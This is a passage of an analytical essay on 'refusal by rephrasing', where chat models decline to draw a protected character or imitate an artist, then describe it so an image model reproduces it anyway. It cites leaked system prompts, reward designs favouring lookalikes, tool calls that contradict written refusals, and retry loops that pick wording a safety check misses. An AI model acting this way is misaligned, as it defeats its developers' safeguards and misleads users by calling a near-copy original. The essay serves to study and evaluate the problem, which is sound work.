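In both pairs, the newer model produced more recognisable content in every category except superheroes. GPT Image 1 refused 40% of the superhero keyword prompts, compared with 25% for DALL·E 3, so refusals probably explain at least part of that exception.

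The table is consistent with better models making feature lists more effective, but it can't establish that. The newer models also had different training data and safeguards, and DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts before drawing. The newer models may also draw better, which would make any character easier to recognise. The Google pair is the cleaner comparison because both models refused few prompts overall, 6% for Imagen 3 and 5% for Imagen 4. A proper test would give several generations of models the same prompts, with the safeguards off, and change one trait at a time.

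Length alone doesn't seem to matter much. Descriptions of 30 and 60 words gave nearly the same average rate in 2026, but in CopyCat, going from 10 to 20 keywords doubled the number of characters drawn. Perhaps 30 words are enough to mention the most distinctive features, and the next 30 add little.

A person might draw the same character from the same prompt, which is a reasonable objection to blaming the image model. The title of a blog post by Hubschmann (2025) is a prompt for an image of an archaeologist adventurer with a hat and a bullwhip. When users of the forum Hacker News discussed that prompt, the commenter MgB2 complained that the result was practically a copy of a promotional photograph of Indiana Jones, although the archaeologist could have been a woman, or Asian, or from another period. Another commenter replied that almost anyone would have guessed Indiana Jones in a game of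 charades, and that a street artist might have drawn something similar.

The reply is right that Indiana Jones is the likely reference. People make the association themselves, as well as it being present in captions, and a user who writes such a prompt may well want him. But an artist who recognised the reference and had been told to avoid Indiana Jones could easily give the adventurer a different face, hat and coat. An image model that receives only the description hasn't been told to avoid him.

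Sag argues that if a user describes a picture so precisely that the image model reproduces it, the infringement comes from the instructions, just as a typewriter can produce any novel if someone types the right words. The comparison fails for the prompt "videogame, plumber", because the image model supplies nearly everything that makes the picture Mario. It fits much better when the prompt lists all of Mario's features, and most of the responsibility then moves to whoever wrote the list, which in refusal by rephrasing is often the chat model.

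## Why does the chat model describe what it has just declined?

There is probably more than one cause. The best-documented one is an instruction. In October 2023 OpenAI apparently told ChatGPT to say that it couldn't reference a recent artist, and then to describe that artist's style to the image model. The cause is less certain for cartoon characters. Related experiments show that a model that refuses in words often still uses its tools to do what it refused. Training that rewards helpful alternatives may also push a model towards lookalikes. It is also reasonable to guess that the model rewords a prompt after it is blocked, but no published log seems to confirm this.

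### Instructions to describe the target

Chat products usually give the chat model a system prompt, which contains instructions that the user doesn't see. Users got ChatGPT to print the one for DALL·E 3 soon after its launch. Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted its rule on artists on 7 October and reported in *Now add a walrus* (2023) that he had extracted the text himself. OpenAI had not confirmed the text when The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* printed it in full. But ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, which is good evidence that it's genuine, because invented instructions would probably vary.

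The rule covered artists whose last work was less than 100 years old, with Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples. If a user asked for one, ChatGPT had to say "I can't reference this artist" without mentioning the policy. It then had to put three things in the tool prompt:

- three adjectives for key aspects of the artist's style
- a movement or era associated with the artist
- the artist's main medium

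This is close to a set of instructions for refusal by rephrasing. Van Gogh is a safe example because the rule let ChatGPT name him. "Swirling, vivid and thickly painted", together with Post-Impressionism and oil paint, would make many people think of Van Gogh.

The rule for public figures, by contrast, required ChatGPT to silently replace any reference to a real person with a generic description that revealed only gender and physique about their identity. The description couldn't include a revealing title, so a president became a "politician" and a pope became a "religious figure".

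The odds calculation for indirect anchoring shows why the two rules should have opposite effects. Suppose each of the three adjectives fits the artist's pictures five times as often as other pictures, and the movement fits all of the artist's pictures but only one in 50 others. Together they multiply the odds in favour of that artist by 5 × 5 × 5 × 50 = 6,250. For a public figure, gender might double the odds and physique triple them, multiplying the odds by six in total. These numbers are invented, and the real gap would be smaller because the adjectives overlap with the movement. There should still be a gap, because the artist rule selects traits that are characteristic of the target, while the public-figure rule removes everything except traits that millions of people share.

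The public-figure rule could still fail if the description kept too much detail. In the examples OpenAI published from an early version of DALL·E 3, LeBron James became "a professional basketball player" and Nelson Mandela became a well-respected elderly black politician. Both descriptions contain more than gender and physique. The early version also sometimes drew public figures in response to vague prompts, such as a request for a famous pop star, so even a properly generic description could produce a real person's likeness.

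OpenAI's designers may have wanted the chat model to give users something close to the artist's style without using the artist's name. The user still received a refusal followed by an attempt at the thing refused, but in that case the chat model was following its instructions.

The October text had no rule for copyrighted characters. Another unconfirmed copy, which Kotrotsos (2023) posted as *Dalle System prompt 27-11*, suggests that one had been added by 27 November. The rule barred ChatGPT from naming or describing copyrighted characters, even indirectly, and required it to describe "a specific different character" with a different colour, hairstyle or other defining feature. This meant changing the picture, not just the words. Changing one feature may not be enough, since a blue Snoopy would still be Snoopy, but ChatGPT could not have followed the rule by listing Snoopy's features.

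The artist procedure was still in place in November, but the admission that ChatGPT couldn't reference the artist was gone. ChatGPT apparently still made a substitution but no longer told the user.

Later instructions make the Snoopy offer harder to explain. *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unconfirmed copy dated 7 August 2025, told the model to refuse image requests that violated policy "without offering suggestions". Two months later, GPT-5 offered Landymore a beagle inspired by Snoopy's general aesthetic. OpenAI may have changed the instructions in between. If it didn't, GPT-5 made the offer despite them, and its training is the more likely cause.

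Some chat models may not have to decide whether to decline an image. The blog post *Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?* reproduces what appear to be instructions that make the chat model a "request router" with no authority to judge what a picture would show. If the instructions are genuine, any refusal based on content should come from elsewhere in the system, so the chat model has less reason to invent a substitute.

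If the extracted text is genuine, instructions are therefore a documented reason why the chat model describes artistic styles it has declined in DALL·E 3. They don't explain well why it describes characters, because the only known instruction about characters discourages describing them.

### Training that rewards an alternative

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a new method of safety training in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, but this method trains models to be as helpful as the safety policy allows. The training begins with examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives.

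In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model produces replies and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe reply has *s* = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low *h*, so it earns little. A reply can score well on *h* either by doing what the user asked or by offering relevant alternatives that serve the user's goals.

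When someone has asked for Snoopy, the most helpful alternative may well be the one most like Snoopy, so the method could reward resemblance to the refused request even though it doesn't do so explicitly. Suppose the helpfulness score rises steadily with resemblance, while the safety score stays at 1 up to some limit and then drops to 0. The closest lookalike that passes the safety grader then earns the highest reward.

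What the model learns would then depend on what the safety grader can see. Here are some invented scores for a request for Snoopy:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Reward if the grader sees the picture | Reward if the grader sees only the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 |
| Ordinary cartoon dog | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Near-copy without the name | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 |
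| Snoopy by name | 1.0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 | 1.0 × 0 = 0 |

The ordinary dog earns the highest reward if the grader sees the picture, but the near-copy does if the grader reads only the text. A lenient grader could still favor the near-copy after seeing the picture. If it treated the near-copy as a minor violation and gave it a safety score of 0.7, the reward would be 0.63, which is higher than the ordinary dog's.

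Yuan and colleagues did not test any of this. They evaluated text replies to about 9,000 safety-related prompts, of which 67% concerned illicit behaviour and the rest sexual content, hate or sensitive information. None of the prompts requested images, and there was no copyright category. They did value helpful alternatives over bare refusals, though. Their separate helpfulness scale gives a bare refusal 1 out of 4 and a concrete alternative that advances the user's stated goal 3.

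Rewarding alternatives doesn't have to make a model less safe. In a controlled comparison in text, human reviewers judged 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the older one more helpful in 30%.

I'd expect text to be the easier case, however, because a less detailed answer usually removes the danger.

 

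A chat model that has learned to make text safe by being vague may do the same with image prompts, where it doesn't work. A general account of how car thieves work is much less useful to a thief than instructions, but a general description of a famous character can still produce the whole character.

Safe-completion training can't be the only reason for such offers, since ChatGPT was already offering substitutes to Tom's Hardware in 2024. OpenAI also isn't alone in wanting more than a bare refusal, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI's reward for offering alternatives is documented, but the idea that this reward favours lookalikes is conjecture.

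### Refusals that depend on names and opening words

A model may also learn to refuse particular wording without learning what the request would lead to. Yuan and colleagues describe how o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material at a distance. It answered the neutral-sounding request in full and refused the more malicious-sounding one. They chose this single example to show the weakness of such training, but DALL·E 3 fits the same pattern in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts*, where it blocked requests for Mario and Batman by name but drew them from descriptions.

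Refusal training may also do little beyond changing how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with the versions that had not had this training. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers measured how much training had changed these probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

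*D* = Σ *P*(token) × log[*P*(token) / *Q*(token)],

where *P* is the trained model's probability and *Q* the untrained one's. *D* is zero where training has changed nothing. Across a set of harmful answers, it was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

The trained models began their replies in very predictable ways. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Those openings themselves prevented many harmful answers. When the researchers forced the untrained Llama 2 to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

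That last result is partly evidence against this explanation. If a refusal at the start of a reply usually keeps the rest of it safe, we wouldn't expect a chat model to refuse Snoopy and then describe him. It may do so because "I can't draw that, but I can draw something similar" is a natural way to continue a refusal, and training that mostly shaped the opening words would have done little to control what "something similar" contains. The user's request is also still in the conversation, so a description of a cartoon dog written just after the word "Snoopy" may well pick up Snoopy's features.

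*ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls safety training in current models shallow, but cites the 2024 work for this, so it adds little evidence about newer commercial models. The experiments support the general idea that refusals can be superficial, but nobody seems to have tested whether this leads a chat model to describe a character it has declined to draw.

### Tool calls that don't follow the refusal

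The tool prompt is separate from the reply that the user reads, and training a model to refuse in one doesn't guarantee that it will refuse in the other. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested this with six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models simulated tools for jobs in fields such as finance and education, then requested forbidden actions, mostly using tricks meant to defeat the models' safeguards. Fixed rules, not another model, decided whether a tool call was forbidden.

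All six models sometimes refused in words and made the forbidden call anyway. The rate depended heavily on the system prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 conversations where its final reply was a refusal, or 79.3%. The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four. When the prompt instead told the models to check that an action was authorised, the rates for all six were between 1% and 31%.

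Cartagena and Teixeira scored the model's final message, after it had finished using its tools, so some models may have fetched the private data before declining to pass it on. In refusal by rephrasing, the chat model declines first and then draws the image. The study is good evidence that a model's words can contradict its tool calls, but its percentages don't measure how often this happens with images.

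*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open models handled matched requests in separate conversations, one without tools and one with them. Of the harmful requests a model refused in plain chat, the share for which it made an unsafe call when it had tools ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the model used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

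The team also looked for a cause inside the models. They averaged each model's internal activity on harmful requests, subtracted the average for benign ones, and treated the difference as a "refusal direction". Activity along this direction is a rough signal of how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. A weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls fairly well. When an unsafe run was compared with a safe one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76–86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

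Restoring the signal to its level in plain chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and less than half for most models. In most of these cases, the model didn't use the tool at all, rather than using it safely. A weaker tendency to refuse is therefore only part of the explanation. The requests with tools also mentioned those tools, so some of the difference from plain chat may come from the wording.

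*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether training models on more text refusals would fix this, using 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 ordinary ones. The training reduced harmful tool calls in some models without damaging normal behaviour, but it broke others in various ways. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for example, stopped calling the tool even for benign requests. The experiment was a small pilot with one run per model, but it suggests that models need separate training for tool use.

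None of these studies involved an image tool. The stereotype study described by Digital Trends is closer, since its models declined to judge faces in words but made the corresponding edits. Together, these related experiments give this cause decent support. They explain why a tool call might follow a refusal better than why the tool prompt would describe the target, because the models in these tests mostly just did the forbidden thing. Copilot's pictures of Mickey Mouse, which appeared under a written refusal and needed no rewording, may be a case of this kind.

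### Blocks treated as errors

The input or output check may still block a request after the chat model has agreed to it. What happens next depends on what the image system returns and how the chat model uses it.

An image tool can send messages to the chat model. In 2023, Willison looked through the data behind one of his ChatGPT conversations and found text from DALL·E 3 stating that the pictures were already on the user's screen and instructing ChatGPT not to list the prompts. An image tool could presumably report a blocked request the same way.

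The chat model might treat a block like any other failed tool call. If a tool rejects a date because it is in the wrong format, the model should correct the date and try again, and training on tool use probably rewards this. A model that has learned this habit could respond to "this request violates our content policy" in the same way, by taking out the name, keeping the rest of the picture as close as possible to what the user wanted, and resubmitting.

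A loop of rewording and retrying can defeat a check without any plan to do so. If each rewording independently has a 20% chance of getting past the check, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The prompt that finally works is one that the check missed, so repeated attempts select for wording that hides the target from the check.

The GPT-5 instructions from August 2025 told the model to explain errors from its scheduling tool to the user, but the section on images did not mention errors. That section did tell the model to refuse requests that violated policy. This may have been meant to cover blocks too, but a model could easily read it as applying only to its own first decision.

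Cartagena and Teixeira reported that blocking forbidden calls had no detectable deterrent effect, but their measure could not show whether models keep trying once blocked. It counted a conversation as unsafe after a single forbidden attempt, and the model got no sign of the blocking until it had made that attempt. A model that stopped after that attempt would have had the same score as one that tried ten more times.

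OpenAI's automatic retry for suggestive pictures in DALL·E 3 changed the drawing and not the wording, so it isn't an example of rewording after a block either. That explanation remains conjecture, but it would be one of the easiest to confirm, because a log of the tool calls would show the block and the next prompt.

### Does the model know what it is doing?

A chat model can produce a recognisable Snoopy without intending to evade a rule. It may prompt the image model for an ordinary cartoon beagle, and the image model may add Snoopy's distinctive features. Or the chat model may list those features itself because they are strongly associated with the user's request. The evasion would be intentional only if the chat model chose the description because it would get the forbidden character past the rule or the check.

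Chat models can describe a well-known character without naming it. For *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), researchers asked GPT-4o to write prompts that would get image models to draw such characters without naming them, and used the resulting pictures as test data. But GPT-4o was following an explicit request, so this is weak evidence about what a chat model does on its own after a refusal.

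A model can also contain information about harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models partway through harmful texts by inserting the markers that normally open an assistant's turn. The models' internal activity at those markers distinguished harmful from harmless text, and the difference became clearer as the text got longer. If the same is true of characters, a chat model halfway through a description of Snoopy may contain a signal that it is describing Snoopy, but that would not show that it chose the description to get around the rule.

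The closest thing to direct evidence comes from the reasoning traces in Cartagena and Teixeira's study, which are notes that some models write before they answer or use a tool. In 222 of the 254 unsafe runs examined for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model identified the attack in its trace and went ahead anyway. In one, it wrote that it would not help bypass security, then tried to read four passwords and keys on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. The classification relied on keywords and has an unknown error rate, so the exact share isn't reliable.

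That trace suggests another possibility for images. A chat model might recognise that its tool prompt is risky but send it anyway, leaving the decision to a later check. This would be careless rather than deceptive, and a bad policy if the check mostly looks for names.

Tool prompts and reasoning traces could help to distinguish these explanations:

| Explanation | Tool prompt | Next prompt after a block | Reasoning trace |
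|---|---|---|---|
| The image model supplies the likeness | General words, few identifying features | Still general | An ordinary dog, with no plan to imitate Snoopy |
| The chat model carries over features by association | Identifying features that the user never mentioned | Some features change, with no clear pattern | What the user would like |
| The chat model leaves the decision to a later check | Identifying features, perhaps even the name | Perhaps no second attempt | The risk, and the check that should catch it |
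| The chat model is trying to get around the rule | Identifying features without the name | Suspicious words go, identifying features stay | Avoiding the block while keeping Snoopy recognisable |

The tool prompt alone can't show whether the chat model acted from association or intent, because either can produce a list of features without a name. A second prompt after a block is better evidence, especially if the pattern holds over many conversations. An explicit statement of intent in the trace would be stronger still, but its absence would prove little. In research cited by Cartagena and Teixeira, models that used a hint to reach an answer mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of cases. A controlled test is also needed to distinguish the chat model's contribution from the image model's.

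OpenAI, unusually, published both the original and rewritten prompts for its early public-figure examples. Those results seem to come from a learned association in the image model, after an honest if imperfect attempt to remove the target. Nobody has published the tool prompts or the reasoning for the Snoopy offer, the Gruffalo or Vanniall's pictures, so there is no good evidence of intent in any of those three cases.

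## When is a substitute a real alternative?

A substitute is a real alternative if it removes whatever the system objected to and still gives the user something useful. If the system declined because the picture would show a particular character or person, viewers shouldn't recognise them in the substitute. If it declined because the scene would do harm, the substitute shouldn't do the same harm. If it declined to imitate an artistic style, there is no agreed test for a substitute, because people disagree about what is wrong with the imitation.

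### Identity and harm

ChatGPT once gave a reasonable version of the standard for characters. In Bleeding Cool's *ChatGPT Won't Copy Artist Styles Including Jim Lee & Frank Frazetta*, an article from the DALL·E 3 period, it declined to draw Marvel's Iron Man and offered a different armoured hero. When the reporter asked how it handled such requests, it said it avoided a character's name, exact appearance and unique characteristics.

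A chatbot can state a good rule and still follow it badly. Bleeding Cool printed the image of the armoured hero but didn't discuss whether he looked like Iron Man. A hero in plain grey plate armour would be a real alternative, but one in a red and gold suit with a glowing disc in his chest would be Iron Man even if ChatGPT called him something else.

Recognition is a useful test only if the viewers would recognise an accurate picture of the target. Most people would not recognise a private individual or a character from a small webcomic. For these targets, the viewers need to know the person or character, or to compare the substitute with reference pictures.

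When a system declines an image because it could cause harm, judging a substitute by whether people would recognise its subject can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a system declines to make a realistic news photograph of a parliament building on fire because people might believe it. An obvious political cartoon of the same fire would be recognisable but probably harmless. A realistic photograph of an invented government building on fire could still fool people, even though they wouldn't recognise the building. The cartoon is the better alternative, although it still shows the parliament building.

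The same goes for graphic violence. Moving a gory scene to a fantasy kingdom changes the characters and setting but keeps the gore. A picture of mourners after a battle leaves out the gore and might serve a novelist just as well.

Some requests raise both objections, as when the MediaPost reporter asked for a violent scene with Snow White. Replacing her with an unnamed princess removes the character but keeps the violence, while a peaceful picture of Snow White removes the violence but keeps her. Whether either substitute is acceptable depends on which objection the developer has. Developers could make this much easier to judge by publishing each rule with the reason for it.

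### Characters and people in court

US copyright can protect a character separately from any particular picture of it. *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015) concerned Mark Towle, who built and sold full-size replicas of the Batmobile, Batman's car. A federal appeals court decided that the car itself was a protected character. Under the court's test, a character qualifies if:

- it has physical as well as conceptual qualities
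- its traits are consistent enough that people recognise it as the same character wherever it appears
- it is especially distinctive and contains some unique elements of expression

The requirement of consistent traits is close to what blind recognition measures, and it can be met without a fixed appearance. The Batmobile's design changed over the decades, but it remained a bat-like, crime-fighting car full of advanced equipment. A substitute that changes only a character's colours or clothes may still show the protected character. The requirement of distinctiveness leaves room for real alternatives, because a stock figure, such as a magician in ordinary magician's clothes, doesn't meet it.

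Copyright doesn't cover a person's face or voice. The closest US equivalent is the right of publicity, which comes from state law and mainly restricts commercial uses of someone's identity.

*Midler v. Ford* (1988) resembles refusal by rephrasing. Ford's advertising agency wanted the singer Bette Midler for a car commercial, and her manager declined. The agency then hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's recording as possible. The commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture, and the agency had permission to use the song. The appeals court still held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product can violate the singer's rights under California law.

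*White v. Samsung* (1992) extended this reasoning to pictures. Samsung ran an advertisement showing a robot in a blonde wig, evening gown and jewellery beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, the television show that Vanna White co-hosted. The court agreed that the robot wasn't a likeness of White under California's publicity statute. It still let her sue under the state's broader common-law right, because the details together left little doubt about whom the advertisement was meant to depict. The details in an image model's picture can likewise combine to identify someone, even if the picture isn't a likeness.

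When the court declined to rehear the case in 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski objected forcefully that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that merely reminded the public of them. His objection holds for chatbots too. Any cartoon beagle will remind some people of Snoopy, so a system that had to avoid every such reminder could hardly draw a cartoon beagle at all. A better standard is whether viewers think the picture *shows* Snoopy. If they only think it looks a bit like him, that usually shouldn't count against the substitute.

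Both publicity cases involved advertisements, so they are less relevant to a picture someone makes for private use. They also arose under California law, and other states and countries have different rules.

### Recognisable but lawful

Recognition is evidence of infringement but not proof, because a recognisable picture can still be lawful. US copyright does not protect a general style. It also does not protect ideas, so anybody may draw a monster in a wood or a wizard at school.

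Copyright also expires. *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that made Mickey Mouse famous, entered the public domain in the United States on 1 January 2024. Anyone there can now copy that version of Mickey, although copyright may still cover features that Disney added in later films, and trademark law may restrict his use as a brand.

The 1928 version of Mickey Mouse shows how policy and law can differ. If a chat model declines to draw any Mickey Mouse, then draws the 1928 version and calls it an "original cartoon mouse", that is still refusal by rephrasing, even though the picture may be lawful. The sensible fix would be to permit the 1928 version and draw it openly.

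Parody may also be lawful. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the Supreme Court considered a version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" by the rap group 2 Live Crew. It held that a commercial parody can be fair use, and that a parody has to recall enough of the original for its audience to recognise what it mocks. A parody of Snoopy would therefore have to be recognisable as Snoopy. Not every funny picture of Snoopy is a parody in the legal sense, and a court would still consider how much the artist took and whether the result could replace the original in the market.

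The opposite mistake is possible too. A close copy of an obscure character may infringe even if no viewer can name it.

### Named authors and the problem of style

ChatGPT's behavior in July 2026 is a useful test of the style question, though in prose rather than pictures. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT starts blocking direct requests to copy an author's style* (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for the opening of a story in the style of Stephen King. ChatGPT said that it couldn't write in King's exact style or closely imitate his voice, but that it could write with "the hallmarks of atmospheric, character-driven horror and small-town dread". It then wrote an "original opening" in the same reply.

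According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT has quietly stopped writing like your favourite author* (2026), the research outlet No Latency published an audit on 15 July in which ChatGPT refused to imitate living authors but still imitated dead ones. By 27 July it was refusing to imitate dead authors too. *Copyright win sorry ChatGPT won't help you write like Hemingway anymore* (Hajdari, 2026) also describes a rule that covers famous authors, living or dead.

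No Latency's audit covered only 35 responses from five chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how consistently any of them behaves. But the chatbots differed greatly when asked to imitate living authors. ChatGPT and Perplexity refused and offered something else, Claude and Copilot complied with caveats about originality, and Gemini simply complied. Companies evidently disagree about whether imitating an author calls for a refusal.

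The best argument that ChatGPT's offer is a proper alternative is that it withholds what belongs to King and supplies character-driven horror about small towns, which many novelists write and none of them owns. As The Next Web notes, US copyright protects particular expression and not style, though an imitation can infringe if it becomes substantially similar to the original. ChatGPT also told the user what it wouldn't do. One Reddit user complained that prompts no longer gave "exactly what I wanted" as they used to, which is slight evidence that the change affected the writing and not just the introduction to it.

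The opposing argument is that ChatGPT did what it had declined to do and called it something else. The user asked for an imitation of King, and ChatGPT answered with a short summary of what King is known for and a story written to match. King's name was still in the conversation while it wrote. If "videogame, plumber" can lead an image model to Mario, "small-town dread" might lead a language model to King, the writer most famous for it, though nobody seems to have tested this. The reply would then give readers much the same imitation as before, with a disclaimer that mostly benefits OpenAI.

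Readers could help settle this. If they read ChatGPT's openings from before and after the change, without knowing the requests, and named King equally often for both, the refusal would have changed little except the label.

Even that result wouldn't settle whether the alternative is good enough, because the answer depends on why OpenAI refuses:

| Possible reason for refusing | Is small-town horror a real alternative? |
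|---|---|
| It might copy King's actual expression | Yes, unless the new text is substantially similar to something he wrote |
| His voice belongs to him | Yes, if readers don't take it for his |
| Cheap imitations could take his readers | Probably not, since a good horror story could do this in any voice |

Writers do raise the last two concerns. The Authors Guild advises its members not to use AI to mimic other writers' distinctive styles and voices. Robert Brauneis, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Law that nobody could previously imitate a creator's personal style so well and so cheaply.

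OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's request for comment, so its reason is unclear. ChatGPT cited copyright when Engadget asked for a mystery in the style of Agatha Christie, and The Next Web concluded that the restriction now probably covers authors still in copyright. But the same article lists Charles Dickens among the authors ChatGPT now avoids. Dickens died in 1870 and his novels have been out of copyright for generations, so either the rule covers more than copyrighted work or ChatGPT applies it too broadly.

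The King offer looks like a real alternative if the objection is to close imitation, because the traits ChatGPT listed are common to a genre. That would change if ChatGPT had listed habits peculiar to King.

The same distinction between shared and distinctive traits applies to pictures. When Bleeding Cool asked for a caped crusader in the style of the comic artist Jim Lee, ChatGPT declined and offered "a general comic book art style". Thousands of artists share that style, so the offer left out almost everything particular to Lee. The 2023 artist rule, which describes a style with three adjectives, a movement and a medium, could keep much more.

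ChatGPT did less well when asked for a superhero in the style of Steve Ditko, the artist who first drew Spider-Man. It produced one "inspired by the comic book art style of the early 1960s". Several artists fit that description, so the picture may have been different enough. But ChatGPT never said it had declined to imitate Ditko, and a user could easily have taken the picture for its best attempt at his style.

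### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The relevant passages are about help in general, not image substitutes, so they settle only some of the questions here.

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells a model that can't fulfil an instruction to say so, and then to follow the remaining instructions or refuse if there is no way to proceed. That passage concerns things beyond a model's capabilities, so applying it to things a model could do but won't would be a stretch. It still supports the general idea of doing part of a task openly.

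OpenAI also tells models to disregard an instruction that conflicts with either the letter or the implied intent of a higher-ranking one. If OpenAI instructs a model not to depict Snoopy, a user's request that describes Snoopy without naming him follows the letter of that instruction but defeats its intent. The rule concerns requests from users and developers, so it doesn't directly cover a lookalike that the model proposes itself. But it would be strange to forbid lookalikes that users request and encourage ones that the model suggests.

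OpenAI has since revised the document, adding a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" on 18 August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes give only the section's title, which suggests more attention to openness but doesn't show how the section treats substitutes. They also record that OpenAI changed the refusal style in September 2025 to safe completion, which rewards helpful alternatives, and expected this to make replies near safety boundaries "more helpful and transparent".

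ChatGPT's refusals to imitate authors don't fit that aim well. According to The Next Web, the December 2025 edition had no written rule against imitating authors in text, and OpenAI made the change without announcing it. ChatGPT told users it was declining, but they couldn't look up the rule or the reason for it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) contains the fullest published norm on partial help. Anthropic wants its model Claude to consider alternatives to outright refusal in borderline cases, but not to help with "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why". If Claude declines all or part of a task, it doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector".

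By that standard, ChatGPT handled King and Jim Lee acceptably and Ditko badly. But a model can meet the standard without making its substitute different enough. It could say it won't draw Snoopy and will offer a lookalike instead, then draw a near-perfect Snoopy, which isn't a real alternative.

Other parts of the constitution are more relevant to that problem. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help people violate intellectual property rights or to create false impressions, even through technically true statements. Calling a near-copy "an original character" seems to create a false impression. Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what a user explicitly requests. By that standard, a lookalike that the chat model suggests would be worse than one the user proposes. That seems right, since the user may never have thought of evading the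 rule without the suggestion.

### A beagle for a birthday card

Suppose someone asks for Snoopy on a birthday card and the chat model declines because the character is protected. It now has to separate the features that identify Snoopy from those that merely make a picture suitable for a card. Here are two possible substitutes:

| Feature | Near-copy | Real alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Coat | White, with black ears and a black spot on the back | Brown, black and white patches |
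| Head | Large and rounded, with a long muzzle | Smaller, with a short, square muzzle |
| Eyes | Small black marks | Large and brown |
| Posture | Upright, like a person | Sitting like a dog |
| Drawing | Spare black outlines and flat colour | Soft watercolour with visible fur |
| Setting | A red doghouse and a small yellow bird | A cake and balloons |

Both pictures show a cheerful cartoon beagle, and both can be prompted without the word "Snoopy". The near-copy keeps every feature that would lead a viewer to identify him, while the alternative keeps the breed, the mood and the occasion.

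Snoopy doesn't look much like a real beagle, which makes this case easier than most. Real beagles usually have brown in their coats and stand on four legs, so making the dog more realistic makes it less like Snoopy while still giving the user the breed they asked for.

Changing one or two features probably wouldn't be enough. Suppose a viewer would give odds of 1 to 20 that an ordinary cartoon dog was Snoopy, and that each of the six features in the table multiplies those odds by four. With all six, the odds are 4⁶/20, or about 205 to 1.

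| Snoopy features removed | Viewer's probability that it is Snoopy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 93% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 6 | 5% |

These numbers are invented, and real features are neither equally informative nor independent. The head probably matters far more than the doghouse, so everyone might still recognise a dog as Snoopy from its head alone. But it is plausible that a famous character has more identifying features than viewers need, so that a designer can remove half of them and the character will still be recognisable.

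A good reply would say that the chat model can't draw Snoopy and then offer a different beagle with a cake. It shouldn't promise a dog "inspired by Snoopy's general aesthetic", as GPT-5 did, because that aesthetic is most of what the alternative needs to leave out.

The alternative also has to suit the person who asked. The watercolour beagle is enough if they just wanted a dog on the card. But if the card is for a child who loves *Peanuts*, a different dog won't do, and making the beagle gradually more like Snoopy would bring back the original problem. The chat model could instead suggest buying a licensed card and offer to write the message inside.

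## How can an evaluation detect it?

An evaluation can detect refusal by rephrasing if it records that the system declined and then asks someone who hasn't seen the request what the picture shows. Most published tests do only one of these.

### Why common tests miss it

A test that scores only the text of the reply would record "I can't draw Snoopy, but here's a different dog" as a refusal, whatever the dog looked like. It would also record a refusal for the models in *Before Retrieval Begins* that declined a request in words after calling a search tool to carry it out.

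By contrast, a test that scores only the picture misses the refusal. CopyCat's DETECT measure counts recognisable characters but doesn't record whether the system had declined to draw them. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 malicious requests for models that handle both text and images. One of its two judgments has the same limit. It looks at the output alone and allows only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" because, without seeing the request, a judge can't distinguish a refusal from an irrelevant answer.

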